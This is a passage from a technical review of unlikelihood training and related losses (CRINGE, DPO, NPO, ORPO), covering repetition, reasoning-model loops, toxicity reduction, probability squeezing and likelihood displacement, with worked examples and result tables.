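Unlikelihood training reduces repetition, and Welleck and colleagues infer from this that the likelihood objective is a primary cause of it. This doesn't follow, because a remedy can work without acting on the cause. Nucleus sampling, for example, also removes most of the repetition without changing the objective or the trained model.

In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) call the view that the likelihood objective causes repetition a "superficial explanation" and attribute the problem to repetition in the training data. They sorted the texts in each of five datasets by how often each text repeats two-word sequences, split each dataset into six parts and trained a GPT-2 on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output, and the models amplified the repetition more than tenfold.

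Their second experiment is a more direct test. They randomly hid repeated phrases from the model's attention during training so that it learned less from them, a method they call repetition dropout. The loss was still ordinary likelihood. They compared this method with other remedies on Wikitext-103, again with greedy decoding. One was ScaleGrad, a 2021 method that alters the gradient to favour words that haven't yet appeared.

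| Training | Repeated four-word runs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 32.6% | 21.98 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 22.9% | 21.93 |
| Likelihood, random words hidden | 22.7% | 23.50 |
| ScaleGrad | 4.4% | 24.72 |
| Likelihood, repeated phrases hidden | 2.1% | 28.26 |
| Human text | 0.3% | – |

So a model trained on likelihood alone doesn't have to repeat itself. The table is weaker evidence against unlikelihood training than it looks, because it omits the sequence-level stage, which produced most of the improvement in the original experiments. Repetition dropout also raises perplexity by 29%, far more than unlikelihood training did. Li, Lan and colleagues present repetition dropout mainly as a way to test their explanation.

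A third school attributes repetition to the network's internal representations of tokens being too similar, and uses contrastive training to make them more distinct. Li, Lan and colleagues argue that these methods, like unlikelihood training and ScaleGrad, all discourage words from the earlier text, and so discourage the model from learning from repeats in the data. When they restricted ScaleGrad to words that really were repeats, 19% of the total, repetition was 6.9%, compared with 10.9% when they applied it to a random 19%. But the random version still removed two-thirds of the repetition, which counts somewhat against the view that repeats in the data are what matters.

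The training data can't fully explain the repetition either. Human text in Wikitext-103 repeats 3.6% of its two-word runs, while the greedy output of a model trained on it repeats 47%. Greedy decoding probably amplifies the pattern, since sampling reduces repetition so much. The most plausible explanation combines several causes: human text contains many legitimate repeats, likelihood training makes the model assign them high probability, and always picking the most probable next word turns them into loops.

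Li, Lan and colleagues extended the argument to larger models. Repetition fell as models grew to 6.7 billion parameters, but a 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a lot. Fine-tuning Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 on instructions and answers with little repetition cut the share of two-word runs that were repeats from 48% to 15%. Fine-tuning it on instructions made from Wikipedia text raised it to 54%. But the two datasets differ in much more than repetition, so this is weaker evidence than the dropout experiment.

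### Loops in reasoning models

Repetition became less of a problem as instruction data improved, but it has returned in reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) count a response as looping if some run of 30 tokens appears at least 20 times. They tested open models on problems from AIME, a high-school mathematics contest. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family looped in 76% of its responses, and a 32-billion-parameter one looped in 37%.

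The most telling result comes from distillation, in which a small "student" model trains on text from a larger "teacher". OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. A student that perfectly learned its teacher's behaviour would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that imperfect learning is a key cause of looping.

They also show how this could happen. Suppose the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time, and the student hasn't learned which of five possible steps is correct. Likelihood is then highest when the student divides the 70% equally among the five steps, which gives each a probability of 0.14 and the restatement 0.30. Greedy decoding picks the restatement, and picks it again when the same situation recurs. In this account, the likelihood objective contributes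 to repetition only in combination with a student that hasn't learned the hard step and a decoder that always takes the top choice.

If this is right, an unlikelihood penalty on the restatement would stop the loop without teaching the student anything about the correct step, so the student would still have to guess among the five. Pipis and colleagues similarly criticise raising the temperature, which makes sampling more random. Loops largely disappear, but the students still write much longer responses than their teacher.

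Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, built 700 problems that tend to induce loops, such as long division to many digits and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Open reasoning models looped on between 15% and 62% of them. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading closed models of 2025, looped on 5% to 7%, and they looped on none of the AIME 2025 problems. Unlike Pipis and colleagues, Duan, Pang and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size, though the loop rate falls from 62% to 50% between the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of one model family and stays near 30% in another.

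They also found that a model often restates the same idea in different words before repeating itself verbatim. A penalty on repeated runs of tokens would miss this earlier stage. Duan and colleagues instead monitor the model's internal state to predict a loop before it begins. *Know When to Stop* uses repetition, along with hedging, abandoned approaches and self-contradiction, to judge separate segments of a chain of thought.

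Mu and colleagues use unlikelihood penalties in training for mathematical reasoning, but they penalise wrong solutions rather than repetition. Repetition would be harder to target here than in Wikipedia text, because a sound chain of thought may need to restate an equation or check a calculation twice, and a rule that penalises every repeated sequence would penalise those steps too.

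## Can unlikelihood training remove harmful or dispreferred responses?

Unlikelihood training can make a small model much less toxic, but in the most direct test it also damaged the model's other abilities. It only slightly reduced leaks of personal data and badly formatted code. There is little evidence on whether it works for dispreferred responses, the ones people like less than an alternative. The DPO paper tested a different loss under the same name, and later researchers put more effort into a variant called CRINGE.

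### When the whole response is bad

A person who rejects a response usually labels the whole response rather than the tokens at fault, so developers have to decide what to penalise. The obvious option is to treat the response as one item with probability $p$ and add $-\log(1-p)$ to the loss.

This does almost nothing, because nearly every response has a tiny probability. A 20-token response with a length-normalised log-probability of −1.2 has a total log-probability of −24, so its probability is about 4 in 100 billion, and the penalty is equally small. As with single tokens, the gradient of the penalty is $p/(1-p)$ times that of $\log p$, so here it is about 26 billion times weaker.

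Developers therefore apply the penalty to each token separately. If each of the 20 tokens has a probability of 0.30, the penalty is 0.36 per token and 7.2 in total, and each token's logit gets a push of −0.30 (with $\alpha$ at 1). That is enough to train on, but the penalty also applies to the harmless words in a bad response.

When unlikelihood training penalises every word of a bad response, most of the penalty can fall on words that aren't wrong. Suppose a model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney", with probabilities of 0.60, 0.80, 0.99, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.30 for the six words. The downward push on each word equals its probability, so "of" is pushed down by 0.99, while "Sydney", the only wrong word, is pushed down by 0.30, about 7% of the total.

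Good examples counteract this, since they contain the same harmless words and the likelihood term raises them. But the two forces don't cancel out. Suppose one particular word always comes next in some context, and nothing in the text so far reveals whether the label will be good or bad. If a share $g$ of these cases are in good examples, the loss is lowest when the word's probability is

$$p = \frac{g}{g + \alpha(1-g)}$$

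With equal numbers of good and bad examples and $\alpha$ at 1, the word's probability ends up at 0.50, even though the word is correct every time. It rises to 0.90 with nine good examples for every bad one, and to 0.99 with equal numbers but $\alpha$ at 0.01. Developers can therefore protect ordinary words by using a small $\alpha$ or many more good examples than bad ones, but a smaller $\alpha$ also weakens the penalty on the words that should be penalised.

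### Toxicity, personal data and code style

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested this token-by-token penalty on three faults. They trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens of web text or Python code. An automatic scorer rated each sentence, or each line of code, for one fault: how likely it was to be toxic, how much personal information it contained, or how often it broke PEP8, the Python style guide. Written as a loss, their unlikelihood objective is

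$$-\sum_{i:\,R(x^i) > t} \log \pi_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{i:\,R(x^i) \le t}\; \sum_{j} \log\big(1 - \pi_\theta(x^i_j \mid \text{earlier text})\big)$$

where $x^i$ is the $i$-th sentence or line, $x^i_j$ is its $j$-th token, $R$ is its reward (the negative of the fault score) and $t$ is a threshold. The model imitates sentences above the threshold, and the loss penalises every token of the others. The weight $\alpha$ was 1 for toxicity and personal data and 0.01 for code.

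They compared this with four other ways to use the same scores:

- Filtering discards documents whose average score is poor.
- Conditional training keeps everything but puts a marker meaning "good" or "bad" before each sentence. Afterwards, the developer asks the model for text that follows the "good" marker.
- Reward-weighted regression gives better-scoring sentences more weight in the likelihood loss.
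- Advantage-weighted regression does the same, but first subtracts the reward that the model expected.

Conditional training did best overall. It reduced the average toxicity of the model's text from 0.0141 under ordinary training to 0.0011. Unlikelihood training also reduced toxicity substantially, but had only a slight effect on personal data and code style. The two reward-weighted methods did poorly on all three.

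The researchers then had InstructGPT act as an adversary, writing prompts over ten rounds that were meant to provoke the fault and built on the ones that had worked best so far. On toxicity, the unlikelihood model was by far the most resistant. The adversary's best prompts drew an average toxicity of 0.96 from the ordinary model and 0.16 from the one with conditional training, while one of the best against the unlikelihood model drew 0.008. But on personal data, the unlikelihood model was the least resistant, and the only one that wasn't clearly better than the ordinary model.

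#### What it cost

To measure what the models had lost, Korbak and colleagues fine-tuned them on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. These are the average scores:

| Training method | After training against toxicity | After training against personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary likelihood | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
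| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |
| No pretraining at all | 53.4 | 53.4 |

Unlikelihood training lowered the model's score by about three points where it worked, but not where it failed. The pattern was similar on another test, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage without fine-tuning. The unlikelihood model had very low accuracy after training against toxicity, but matched the ordinary model after training against personal data. On code, it slightly improved style but had the lowest score of any method for writing programs that run correctly.

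Some of the model's resistance to toxic prompts may therefore come from the damage, because a carefully written prompt is less likely to elicit toxic output from a model that makes poor use of the preceding text.

The threshold may explain some of the damage. For toxicity it was 0.00078, which must refer to the toxicity score itself, since rewards are never positive. If so, the loss penalised any sentence the classifier gave more than a 0.08% chance of being toxic, which would include a lot of harmless text. Conditional training used an even lower threshold and did little damage, but it only teaches the model to associate the sentences it marks as bad with the "bad" marker, and never lowers their probability.

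It's less clear why the penalty did so little to reduce personal data. One plausible reason is that it pushes a token down in proportion to the token's probability. Insults use a small set of common words, but each digit of a phone number has a probability of perhaps 0.1, and a surname is one of thousands. The penalty therefore pushes only weakly on any one digit or surname, and the model still produces some number or name. Korbak and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

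They also tried training models the ordinary way first, then applying each of the five methods for only the last half or last tenth of the data. None of these models did as well as one that used conditional training from the start. This matters because developers who use unlikelihood training against harmful text would normally apply it to a finished model.

### The baseline in the DPO paper

Rafailov and colleagues included a method they call "Unlikelihood" in their experiments and cite the original paper for it, but the loss is different. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, it amounts to

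$$-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \;+\; \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. This minimises $\log p$ for the rejected response, as He and Glass did, instead of adding $-\log(1-p)$ for each of its tokens.

The DPO researchers tested unlikelihood training fully on only one task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, ranked them with a sentiment classifier, and trained GPT-2-large on the resulting pairs. They tried four values of $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 1. DPO earned the highest reward at every level of drift from the reference model, ahead of unlikelihood training and PPO.

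On summarisation and dialogue, they dropped the baseline because its responses were mostly meaningless. One summary of a Reddit post begins "girl when when when" and keeps repeating "when". Unlikelihood training was invented to fix this kind of repetition, which occurred here even under random sampling, a method that normally prevents loops.

Rafailov and colleagues blame unconstrained minimisation of the likelihood. The loss can always fall further by making the rejected response less probable, however small $\alpha$ is. DPO pushes in the same two directions, but weights each pair by

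$$\beta\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(h_l - h_w)\big)$$

where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the log-ratios to the reference model for the preferred and rejected responses. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the second factor is 0.5 at the start of training. Once the gap between the log-ratios reaches 50, it is 0.007, so that pair has almost stopped affecting the model. The baseline continues to push at full strength.

This explanation is convincing for the loss used in the experiment, but it doesn't apply to the original unlikelihood loss, whose penalty has a lower limit and fades as a token becomes rare. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against minimising $\log p$ without a limit, but very weak evidence against unlikelihood training.

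### CRINGE: contrasting a bad token with a likely one

The unlikelihood penalty gives no indication of what the model should write instead. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, try to supply this by pairing each bad token with a single alternative. The team included Jason Weston, who also worked on the original unlikelihood paper. The name stands for "ContRastive Iterative Negative GEneration", and the loss for one bad token works as follows:

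1. Take the $k$ tokens with the highest logits at that position, leaving out the bad token.
2. Sample one of them according to its probability. Call its logit $s^+$ and that of the bad token $s^-$.
3. Add $\log\big(1 + \exp(s^- - s^+)\big)$ to the loss.

Good responses still get the ordinary likelihood loss. If the bad token's logit is 3 and the alternative's is 2, the CRINGE loss is 1.31. It pushes the bad token's logit down by 0.73 and the alternative's up by the same amount, and doesn't affect the other logits. Once the alternative leads by 3, the loss is 0.05 and both pushes are close to zero.

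In terms of probabilities, the push equals $p^-/(p^- + p^+)$, where $p^-$ and $p^+$ are the probabilities of the bad token and the alternative. This makes it easy to compare with the unlikelihood penalty at the same weight:

| Probability of the bad token | Probability of the alternative | Unlikelihood push on the bad token | CRINGE push on the bad token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.15 | −0.70 | −0.82 |
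| 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.20 |
| 0.001 | 0.30 | −0.001 | −0.003 |

The unlikelihood and CRINGE losses differ most where many tokens are plausible and none is dominant, as with names or phone numbers. CRINGE pushes the bad token's probability down much more strongly in these cases because it compares the token with other plausible tokens, while unlikelihood compares it with a probability of 1.

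*Some things are more CRINGE than others* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2023) repeats an earlier argument that unlikelihood training may accidentally make low-quality or rare tokens more likely. The concern about low-quality tokens is justified, since the penalty raises the probability of tokens the model already prefers, even if they are poor. Rare tokens are less of a concern, at least judging by the logits, because they get almost no upward push.

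CRINGE doesn't fully solve either problem. The alternative token is the model's own guess, which Adolphs and colleagues describe as treating the model as an "approximate oracle", and that guess may be as bad as the token it replaces. CRINGE also penalises harmless words. In the example about Sydney, training would give "of" a downward push of nearly 1 and raise some other word in its place.

Adolphs and colleagues compared CRINGE with unlikelihood training and several other methods on three tasks: avoiding toxic replies, avoiding contradictions, and open-ended dialogue. For the toxicity task, they fine-tuned a 400-million-parameter chatbot on examples labelled safe or unsafe. They measured how often it replied safely to toxic prompts and how closely its replies to normal prompts matched human ones. They report that one round of CRINGE outperformed most of the alternatives, and that a second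 round made it best overall on all three tasks.

In the second round, a classifier labels the trained model's own responses as good or bad, and the researchers train it on these too. Sequence-level unlikelihood training also uses the model's own text, with a repetition counter in place of the classifier, so the results after two rounds don't isolate the effect of the CRINGE loss.

### When one response is merely worse

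Toxic replies are bad in themselves, but most preference data only records that one response is worse than another. To use such data for unlikelihood training, developers have to label each response as good or bad. *Unified-Language-Model-Alignment*, the code for a method called ULMA, takes Anthropic's comparisons of responses for helpfulness and harmlessness and simply labels every preferred response 1 and every rejected response 0. Unlikelihood training is one of seven methods the code runs on Vicuna, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

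Labels of 1 and 0 show which response was preferred but not how good either one is. Unlikelihood training therefore penalises every token of the slightly worse response when both are good, and teaches the model to imitate the less harmful one when both are harmful. The ULMA researchers address the second problem by having GPT-4 rewrite the preferred answers in the harmlessness data. They report that this made models trained with SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and ULMA significantly more harmless. Good responses labelled 0 are still penalised.

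Xu and colleagues measured how much this conversion costs, though with CRINGE instead of unlikelihood training. Their pairwise version multiplies the whole loss for a pair, likelihood term included, by a gate:

$$\sigma\left(\frac{b - M}{\tau}\right), \qquad M = \log p(y_w \mid x) - \log p(y_l \mid x)$$

$M$ is the margin by which the model favours the preferred response, $b$ sets how large a margin is enough, and $\tau$ sets how gradually the gate closes. With $b$ at 0 and $\tau$ at 10, the gate is 0.73 when the model favours the rejected response by 10, and 0.05 when it favours the preferred response by 30. The gate has much the same role as the weight in DPO, but without a reference model. Because the gate uses total log-probabilities, the margin tends to be lower when the preferred response is longer than the rejected one.

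Xu and colleagues tested the methods on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for following instructions. All the models started from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA that had been fine-tuned on 10,000 demonstrations. They then learned from 10,000 human comparisons. A language model judged their answers to 805 prompts against those of an older OpenAI model. In the second round, the researchers sampled four responses to each of 20,000 new prompts and used a reward model to pick the best and worst as a new pair.

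| Method | Win rate, first round | Win rate, second round |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 36.7% | – |
| CRINGE with good and bad labels | 45.9% | 47.7% |
| PPO | 48.5% | – |
| DPO | 50.2% | 53.6% |
| Pairwise CRINGE | 52.0% | 54.7% |

Even crude labels raised the win rate by 9 points in the first round, whereas SFT on 52,000 demonstrations reached only 39.2%. The CRINGE models also learned to imitate the preferred responses, so some of that gain must come from imitation. The gate adds another 6 points on the same data, so treating a worse response as simply bad discards useful information.

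The evidence that pairwise CRINGE outperforms DPO and PPO is weaker than the abstract suggests. The main comparison is between pairwise CRINGE's win rate of 54.7% after two rounds and DPO's 50.2% after one. When both methods have had the same number of rounds, pairwise CRINGE leads DPO by 1.8 points after one round and 1.1 after two, and a win rate measured on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.8 points. When a language model supplied the preferences instead of people, pairwise CRINGE led by 3.8 points in the first round, but the DPO figure came from a single training run in an earlier paper.

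Both versions of CRINGE nearly solved the repetition problem, as did DPO. Xu and colleagues trained a medium-sized GPT-2 on 49,285 pairs in which the rejected response contained a repeat. The SFT model produced about 15 repeated three-token runs per response, compared with 0.9 for people. One round of CRINGE with good and bad labels reduced this to 1.2, but also slightly reduced the responses' overlap with human text, from .1165 to .1125. The pairwise version reduced repeats to 1.4 and raised the overlap to .1236.

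### A student project with a different result

An unreviewed student project from a 2025 Stanford course reached a much more favourable conclusion about the unlikelihood penalty. A model trained with the penalty on 8,000 preference pairs won 88% of comparisons against the model it started from, while one trained with DPO on 60,000 pairs won about 75%. A model given unlikelihood training and then DPO won 97.7%.

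But the project added the unlikelihood penalty to the DPO loss, so it compared DPO with and without the penalty, not unlikelihood training against DPO. Preference datasets often contain responses from other models, which the model in training might never produce, so penalising them may achieve little. The project instead penalised the starting model's most probable response, although no one had judged that response to be bad. It applied the penalty only for prompts where the model in training gave the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one.

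The model was small, a version of Qwen 2.5 with half a billion parameters, and only a reward model evaluated its responses. A response counted as a win if it scored higher than the starting model's response to the same prompt. Penalising the responses that the starting model tends to give moves the new model away from the text it is compared with, which could raise or lower quality. The report acknowledges that the trained model may have learned a style that happens to score well with the reward model, and calls for perplexity and diversity tests and human evaluation.

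The DPO baseline may also have been weak. SimPO's developers found that it outperformed DPO, but here it did worse, with win rates between 54% and 69%. The student attributes this to limited tuning.

As written, the formula applies $-\log(1-p)$ to the probability of the whole response, which would have almost no effect for a response of ordinary length. Presumably the code applied the penalty token by token. The unlikelihood loss did only slightly better than the alternatives. With the full dataset, it won 89.8% of comparisons, against 89.3% for minimising $\log p$ and 89.0% for a third penalty, which compares the response's probability with its probability under the reference model. If the gain is real, it probably comes from penalising the model's own text rather than from the choice of loss.

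## Why can lowering probabilities damage a model, and when does it help?

Penalties can damage a model because developers choose which text loses probability but not which text gains it. The damage tends to be worst when the penalised response was already improbable, or when it closely resembles the response the developers want. Penalties help when they fall on mistakes the model makes and its next most likely alternatives are better.

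### Where the removed probability goes

Penalising an improbable token mostly raises the probability of the most probable one. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect, and it follows from the softmax function. Minimising $\log p$ for one token raises the other tokens' logits in proportion to their probabilities, so a token that holds most of the probability gets most of the increase. The others can lose probability even though their logits have risen.

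Suppose a position has four possible tokens, and a single training step adds the pushes to the logits in full:

| Token | Before | After minimising log p of D | After minimising log p of A | After an unlikelihood penalty on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.692 | 0.450 | 0.601 |
| B | 0.250 | 0.203 | 0.359 | 0.250 |
| C | 0.140 | 0.102 | 0.180 | 0.140 |
| D | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.011 | 0.010 |

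Minimising $\log p$ for D lowers D's probability by only 0.008 but raises A's by 0.092. Nearly all of that gain comes from B and C, which the loss does not penalise. Penalising A instead raises the probability of every other token.

The unlikelihood penalty on D changes almost nothing, because its gradient is $p/(1-p)$ times the gradient from minimising $\log p$, or about a hundredth as large. The original unlikelihood loss therefore mostly avoids the squeezing caused by penalising rare tokens. The risk is greater for methods that minimise $\log p$. DPO does this for the rejected response, though with a weight that shrinks as training succeeds.

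Ren and Sutherland prove that, in a simple classifier, the penalised option always loses probability and the most probable of the others always gains. The remaining options only tend to lose probability, and this tendency gets stronger as the distribution becomes more peaked and the penalised option less probable. If all options start out equally probable, all except the penalised one gain equally. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces the effect in small softmax models, and *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from tokens to whole responses.

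#### The experiment

To look for squeezing in language models, Ren and Sutherland trained models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. They also tracked the log-probabilities of responses outside the training data, such as paraphrases of the preferred and rejected responses, answers to other questions and random strings of words. During DPO, nearly every response they tracked became less probable, including the preferred responses.

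They found the missing probability in the model's top choices. At each position in a preferred response, they took the model's most probable token, given the response up to that point. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. For comparison, SFT raised the log-probability of the preferred responses themselves from −130 to −90. The rise shows that the model's predictions became more peaked, but not that they became better, because the top choices needn't form a sensible response. Ren and Sutherland suggest that more peaked predictions make repeated phrases more likely. If so, squeezing could help explain why the DPO paper's "unlikelihood" baseline, which minimised $\log p$ without a limit, wrote "when" over and over.

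Squeezing should be worst for rejected responses that the model would rarely write, such as those written by people or other models. To test this explanation, Ren and Sutherland ran SFT on the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones, then ran DPO as usual. SFT makes the rejected responses more probable, so DPO's penalty on them should cause less squeezing.

Before DPO, the model with the extra SFT was slightly worse than the ordinary one, winning 47% of comparisons with either ChatGPT or Claude 3 as the judge. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. The other responses also lost probability more slowly, as the explanation predicts. But the extra SFT trained the model on twice as many responses, many of them reasonable, which might explain some of the improvement.

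### When the preferred response loses probability too

DPO's loss can fall while the preferred response becomes less probable, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities. Suppose the preferred response's log-probability falls from −20 to −25 and the rejected one's from −22 to −40. The gap grows from 2 to 15, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.24. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the fall in the preferred response's probability "likelihood displacement". It is harmless if the lost probability goes to equally good responses, but that probability can also go to responses that mean the opposite.

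They showed this in about the simplest setting possible. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to agree or disagree in one token. After a round of SFT, they ran DPO on a single prompt with one preferred and one rejected token, and averaged the results over ten prompts:

| Model | Preferred token | Rejected token | Largest fall in the preferred token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
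|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | variants of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | variants of "no", but also "yes", "Yeah" |

Squeezing alone can't explain these results. Because both tokens follow the same prompt, the upward push that penalising the rejected token gives the other logits cancels the downward push from raising the preferred token. If each logit could move independently, the preferred token would gain probability and the rejected one would lose it.

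But training adjusts parameters that many predictions share. In an example from *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), training a handwritten-digit classifier for one step on an image of a 4 also makes it more likely to classify a 9 as a 4, but hardly affects how it classifies a 0. In a language model, a token's logit is the inner product of a vector representing the text so far and a vector for that token. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the text vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector.

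Suppose these vectors had only two entries, one for negation and one for emphasis, with "No" at (1, 0), "Never" at (1.5, 1) and "Yes" at (−1, 0). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−0.5, −1). A step in that direction lowers the logit of "Never" by 1.75 and that of "No" by 0.5, and raises that of "Yes" by 0.5. This widens the gap between "No" and "Never" by 1.25, as intended, but also makes "Yes" more likely relative to both. Because "No" and "Never" both express negation, subtracting one from the other removes most of it, and in this example reverses its sign.

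#### Predicting which examples cause it

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of how similar two responses look to the model, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

$H_w$ is the sum of the model's text vectors over all positions in the preferred response, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected response. The angle brackets denote the inner product. If $H_w$ is (3, 1) and $H_l$ is (4, 2), the score is 14 − 10 = 4. If $H_l$ is (1, −2) instead, the score is 1 − 10 = −9. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability.

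To test the measure, they ranked the pairs in a preference dataset by CHES and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The higher a group's scores, the more the probability of its preferred responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict the fall. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the preferred one, so the unnormalised score partly reflects length.

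#### A model that learned to refuse less

The most worrying result comes from safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. For each unsafe prompt, they sampled two responses from the model and marked a refusal as preferred over an answer. If both responses were refusals or both were answers, they used a small reward model to pick the better one. They then trained each model on its pairs with DPO.

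On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so training mostly penalised one refusal for being slightly worse than another. Probability moved from refusals to the opposite kind of response, much as it did with "No" and "Never".

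Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores made DPO increase refusals instead. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but keeping more made the refusal rate fall again. Training on human-labelled responses from a variety of models didn't cause the problem either. The researchers accept that displacement may often be harmless in general instruction training, where DPO has a good record.

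### How to limit the damage

Removing near-identical pairs eliminates the cause of the problem but can require discarding most of the data. The alternative is to change the loss.

#### Adding an SFT term

The simplest change is to add an SFT loss on the preferred response, which constantly pushes its probability up. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, this prevented the fall in refusals, though filtering the data raised refusals more. Unlikelihood training already includes such a term.

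The weight of the term is hard to choose, as Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking DPO*. With a weight of $\alpha$ on the SFT term, the push on the preferred response's log-probability is

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(\beta(h_l - h_w)\big) + \alpha$$

where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are again the log-ratios to the reference model. With the common settings of $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, DPO contributes 0.05 at the start and the SFT term contributes 1. DPO's share then shrinks as the gap grows. Training becomes mostly imitation of the preferred responses, with a risk of overfitting and of moving far from the reference model. In a simple example with two probabilities, a weight of 0.1 was too small to fix DPO's problem and a weight of 10 was excessive.

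#### Using the reference model more directly

DPO's reference model doesn't stop both responses from losing probability. It only determines how large the gap between them must be before the push shrinks. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images as well as text, argues that the push often shrinks too little when the rejected response is easy to tell apart from the preferred one. The loss is then small, but the push on the rejected response is still large enough to cause squeezing.

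DPO-Positive, a variant of DPO, adds a penalty whenever the preferred response becomes less probable than it was under the reference model. Cho and colleagues point out that the loss can still approach its minimum if the rejected response's probability goes to zero, regardless of the preferred response's probability.

Their own method, Bounded-DPO, removes that option. In place of the rejected response's probability, it uses a mixture:

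$$\pi_{\text{mix}} = \lambda\,\pi_\theta + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the reference model gives the rejected response a probability of 0.10, the mixture can't fall below 0.05. Once it reaches that limit, the loss can fall further only if the preferred response becomes more probable. For a single pair, if the loss falls at every step, the preferred response provably keeps at least $1-\lambda$ of its original probability. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, its log-probability can fall by at most 0.69. This is a much stronger guarantee than DPO offers, though the proof doesn't cover training on many pairs that share parameters.

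#### A penalty that fades

Another option is to stop lowering a response's probability once it is low enough. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) developed a loss that does this in *Negative Preference Optimization*. They designed it for unlearning, which means making a model behave as if it had never seen certain training data. The usual method was gradient ascent, which minimises $\log p$ on the text to be forgotten. It soon caused what they call catastrophic collapse, in which the model lost its general abilities and wrote gibberish.

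Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) is DPO without the preferred response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The gradient of the NPO loss is that of $\log p$ multiplied by a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks as the response becomes less probable than it was under the reference model. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the weight is 0.54 once the log-probability has fallen by 10, and 0.01 once it has fallen by 50. Under gradient ascent, the weight stays at 1. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues prove that the model's distance from its starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

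The researchers tested NPO on TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. Llama-2-7B-chat first learned about all the authors and then had to forget some of them. Forgetting counted as successful if a statistical test found no significant difference, at the 0.05 threshold, between the resulting model and one that had never seen those authors. This is a lenient criterion, because failing to detect a difference doesn't prove that there is none. When the model had to forget 5% of the authors, only methods based on NPO passed. At 10%, NPO with an added SFT loss on the other authors was the only method that passed while preserving most of the model's abilities. With a larger weight on that loss, it passed even at 50% and 90%.

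The SFT loss also improved forgetting, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it preserves the form of a normal answer, so the model gives a fluent wrong answer instead of nonsense, as a model without the knowledge would.

NPO and the unlikelihood penalty both weaken as training lowers probabilities, but for different reasons. The unlikelihood penalty is weak on any token with a low probability. NPO's weight depends on how far the response's probability has fallen, so even a response that was improbable from the start is penalised at full strength at first. NPO therefore limits how long squeezing can continue but doesn't prevent it. This limitation matters less in unlearning, where the model has trained on the penalised text and usually gives it a high probability.

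#### ORPO and the odds ratio

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, drew directly on unlikelihood training. They had fine-tuned a small model on preferred responses alone and found that the rejected ones became more probable too, since both kinds were similar in style. They cite Welleck and colleagues' success with a penalty and add one to SFT, using the odds $P/(1-P)$ of each response:

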